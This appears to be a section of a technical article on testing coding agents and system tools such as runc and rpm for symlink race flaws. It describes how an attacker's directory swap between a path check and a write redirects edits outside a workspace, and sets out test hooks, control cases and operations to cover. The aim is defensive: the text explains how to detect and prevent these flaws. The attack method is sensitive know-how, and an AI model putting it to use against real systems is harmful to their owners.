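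Naeem and Henry tried to trigger a flaw in chrony, a program that keeps a computer's clock accurate, and succeeded once in 1,200 attempts. At that rate, by the earlier formula for repeated writes, a test with 200 independent runs would pass on the faulty program about 85% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% would take nearly 3,600 runs. For a flaw in the Cyrus IMAP mail server, none of 200 attempts with natural timing succeeded, but all ten attempts succeeded when the researchers controlled the order of events.

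The success rate also depends on the machine. For one container program, it varied from 0.10% to 1.6% across identical virtual machines. A test may therefore need more runs on a build server than on a developer's laptop.

Testing with random timing is especially misleading after a partial repair. If a developer adds a re-check that shortens the gap from two minutes to a few microseconds, a test that used to fail will nearly always pass, even though the flaw is still there.

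Adding a fixed delay between the check and the write makes the test more reliable, but the developer still has to guess how long the swap will take. In the runc tests, delays of up to 100 microseconds were always too short, and delays of one millisecond or more always worked. A millisecond might not be enough on a slower or busier machine, so the test should instead wait until the swap is complete.

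### A test that pauses the writer

Naeem and Henry built a Linux tool called Chronos that stops a program just before the system call that uses the path, lets a separate process with only an attacker's permissions make the swap, and then lets the program continue. The swap redirected the operation in all 100 runs on the vulnerable version of runc and failed in all 50 runs on the repaired version.

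A developer with access to an agent's source code can get the same control with a test hook, a point in the code where a test can pause the writer:

1. Create a temporary directory containing `workspace` and `outside`. Put an ordinary file at `workspace/build/report.txt` and a marker file at `outside/report.txt`, both with the same text.
2. Request an edit through the agent's normal editing tool. A script can take the place of the model and approve the edit.
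3. Pause the writer after its last path check and before it opens the file for writing.
4. Rename `build` and put a symlink to `outside` in its place. Confirm that the path now leads to the marker file.
5. Let the writer continue, and wait for it to finish.
6. Confirm that the marker file's contents and permissions are unchanged and that `outside` contains no new files.
7. Delete the temporary directory.

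The marker needs the same text as the original. Otherwise, a tool that replaces one passage would not find that passage in the marker and would leave the marker unchanged for a reason unrelated to path safety. A content hash check could also reject the write because the text differs, which would hide a missing path check.

The test should fail if anything in `outside` has changed, even if the writer then reports an error. It should pass if nothing there has changed and the writer either refused the edit because the path changed or wrote the new text into the original, renamed directory. Any other result should count as inconclusive, for example if the writer never reached the hook or stopped because of an unrelated error.

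An inconclusive result must not count as a pass. Natural attempts on the vulnerable runc version produced 685 refusals in 2,000 runs, so an error message alone doesn't show that the code is safe. Naeem and Henry also tried two simpler checkers that tested only for damage. Both classified the vulnerable version as fixed in 800 trials in which the change had not taken effect before runc used the path.

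The hook's position determines which gap the test covers. A pause before the re-check tests the approval gap, and a pause after it tests the write gap, so an agent that re-checks needs both tests. Testing a writer that uses handles requires a pause before it opens each directory and another before the final rename.

A later code change can leave the hook in the wrong place. In the Claude Code flaw that CodeAnt AI found, other file operations came between the second check and the write. A hook placed straight after that check would still have exposed the flaw, but one placed before it would not. Chronos avoids this by stopping the system call itself. Testing a swap halfway through a single kernel lookup requires a pause inside the kernel, because a source-code hook or a pause at the start of a system call comes too early.

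Developers should leave the hook out of released versions, since anyone able to trigger it could lengthen the gap.

### Control cases

A writer that rejects every edit would leave the marker unchanged, so the test also needs cases where the edit should succeed. Other controls vary the timing or the type of change.

| Control | Expected result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes during the pause | The edit succeeds | The writer refuses ordinary edits |
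| An unrelated workspace file changes | The edit succeeds | The check is too broad |
| The symlink is there before the permission check | The agent refuses or shows the outside path | The agent mishandles planted links |
| The symlink appears while approval is pending | The marker stays unchanged | The agent relies on the old check |
| `build` becomes a link to another workspace directory | Files in that directory stay unchanged | The agent checks only the workspace boundary |
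| Another ordinary directory takes the name `build` | Files in that directory stay unchanged | The agent checks only for symlinks |
| A developer temporarily removes the protection | The test fails | The test cannot detect the flaw |

The last control is the most important, because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Naeem and Henry undid three repairs in 13 different ways and ran each version 20 times. Chronos never classified any version as fixed. It found eight vulnerable in every run. The other five gave inconclusive results because the flaw had moved to a system call that Chronos wasn't set to pause.

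### Operations to cover

A repair can protect one operation and miss another, as OpenClaw's did. Naeem and Henry found that all 22 repairs they tested against the original attack stopped it. When variants of the attack targeted other places where the program still used a path by name, only 12 of 14 repairs stopped them.

One of the incomplete repairs was in rpm, a Linux package manager. Version 4.18.0 changed file permissions through a handle, except when an upgrade left a file's contents unchanged. In that case it still used the file's name, and in the test it changed the permissions of a file outside the intended directory. Version 4.18.1 fixed this. Natural attempts succeeded in 23 of 100 runs before the first repair and 17 of 100 after it, so a single run could have missed the flaw and made either version look safe.

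For a coding agent, the tests should cover at least these operations:

| Operation | When to pause | What to check in `outside` |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Before the writer creates the file | There is no new file, even an empty one |
| Edit | Before the writer opens the file, and before it creates or renames any temporary file | The marker is unchanged and there are no temporary files |
| Delete | Before the writer deletes the file | The marker still exists |
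| Rename | Before the rename, with separate tests for a changed source and a changed destination | No file has left or arrived |
| Create a directory (`mkdir`) | Before the writer creates each directory | There is no new directory |
| Apply a patch | Before each file operation in the patch | None of the changes above has occurred |

A patch tool needs its own tests, even if it uses the same functions as the other tools, because one patch can change several files. If `build` changes after the first file is edited, the writer may refuse to edit the second. The test should confirm that the agent tells the user which files changed.

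Undo, permission changes and archive extraction also need tests if the agent supports them. Developers have to run the tests separately on macOS and Windows because the code that writes files may use different system calls there.

These tests are quick enough to run after every code change. Naeem and Henry ran Chronos on 30 standard GitHub build machines, and all 120 results were correct. The median run took less than half a second, excluding the time to build the program. They evaluated their own tool on containers and system software, not coding agents, but the part of an agent that writes files depends on the same kinds of file operations.

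Keeping the tests after a repair also helps catch later changes that bring a flaw back. The code change that fixed runc's 2021 flaw reintroduced an older path flaw that runc's developers had already fixed. When Naeem and Henry ran their test for the older flaw on that code change, the test failed. The advisory listing the affected versions came 21 months after the first of them was released.
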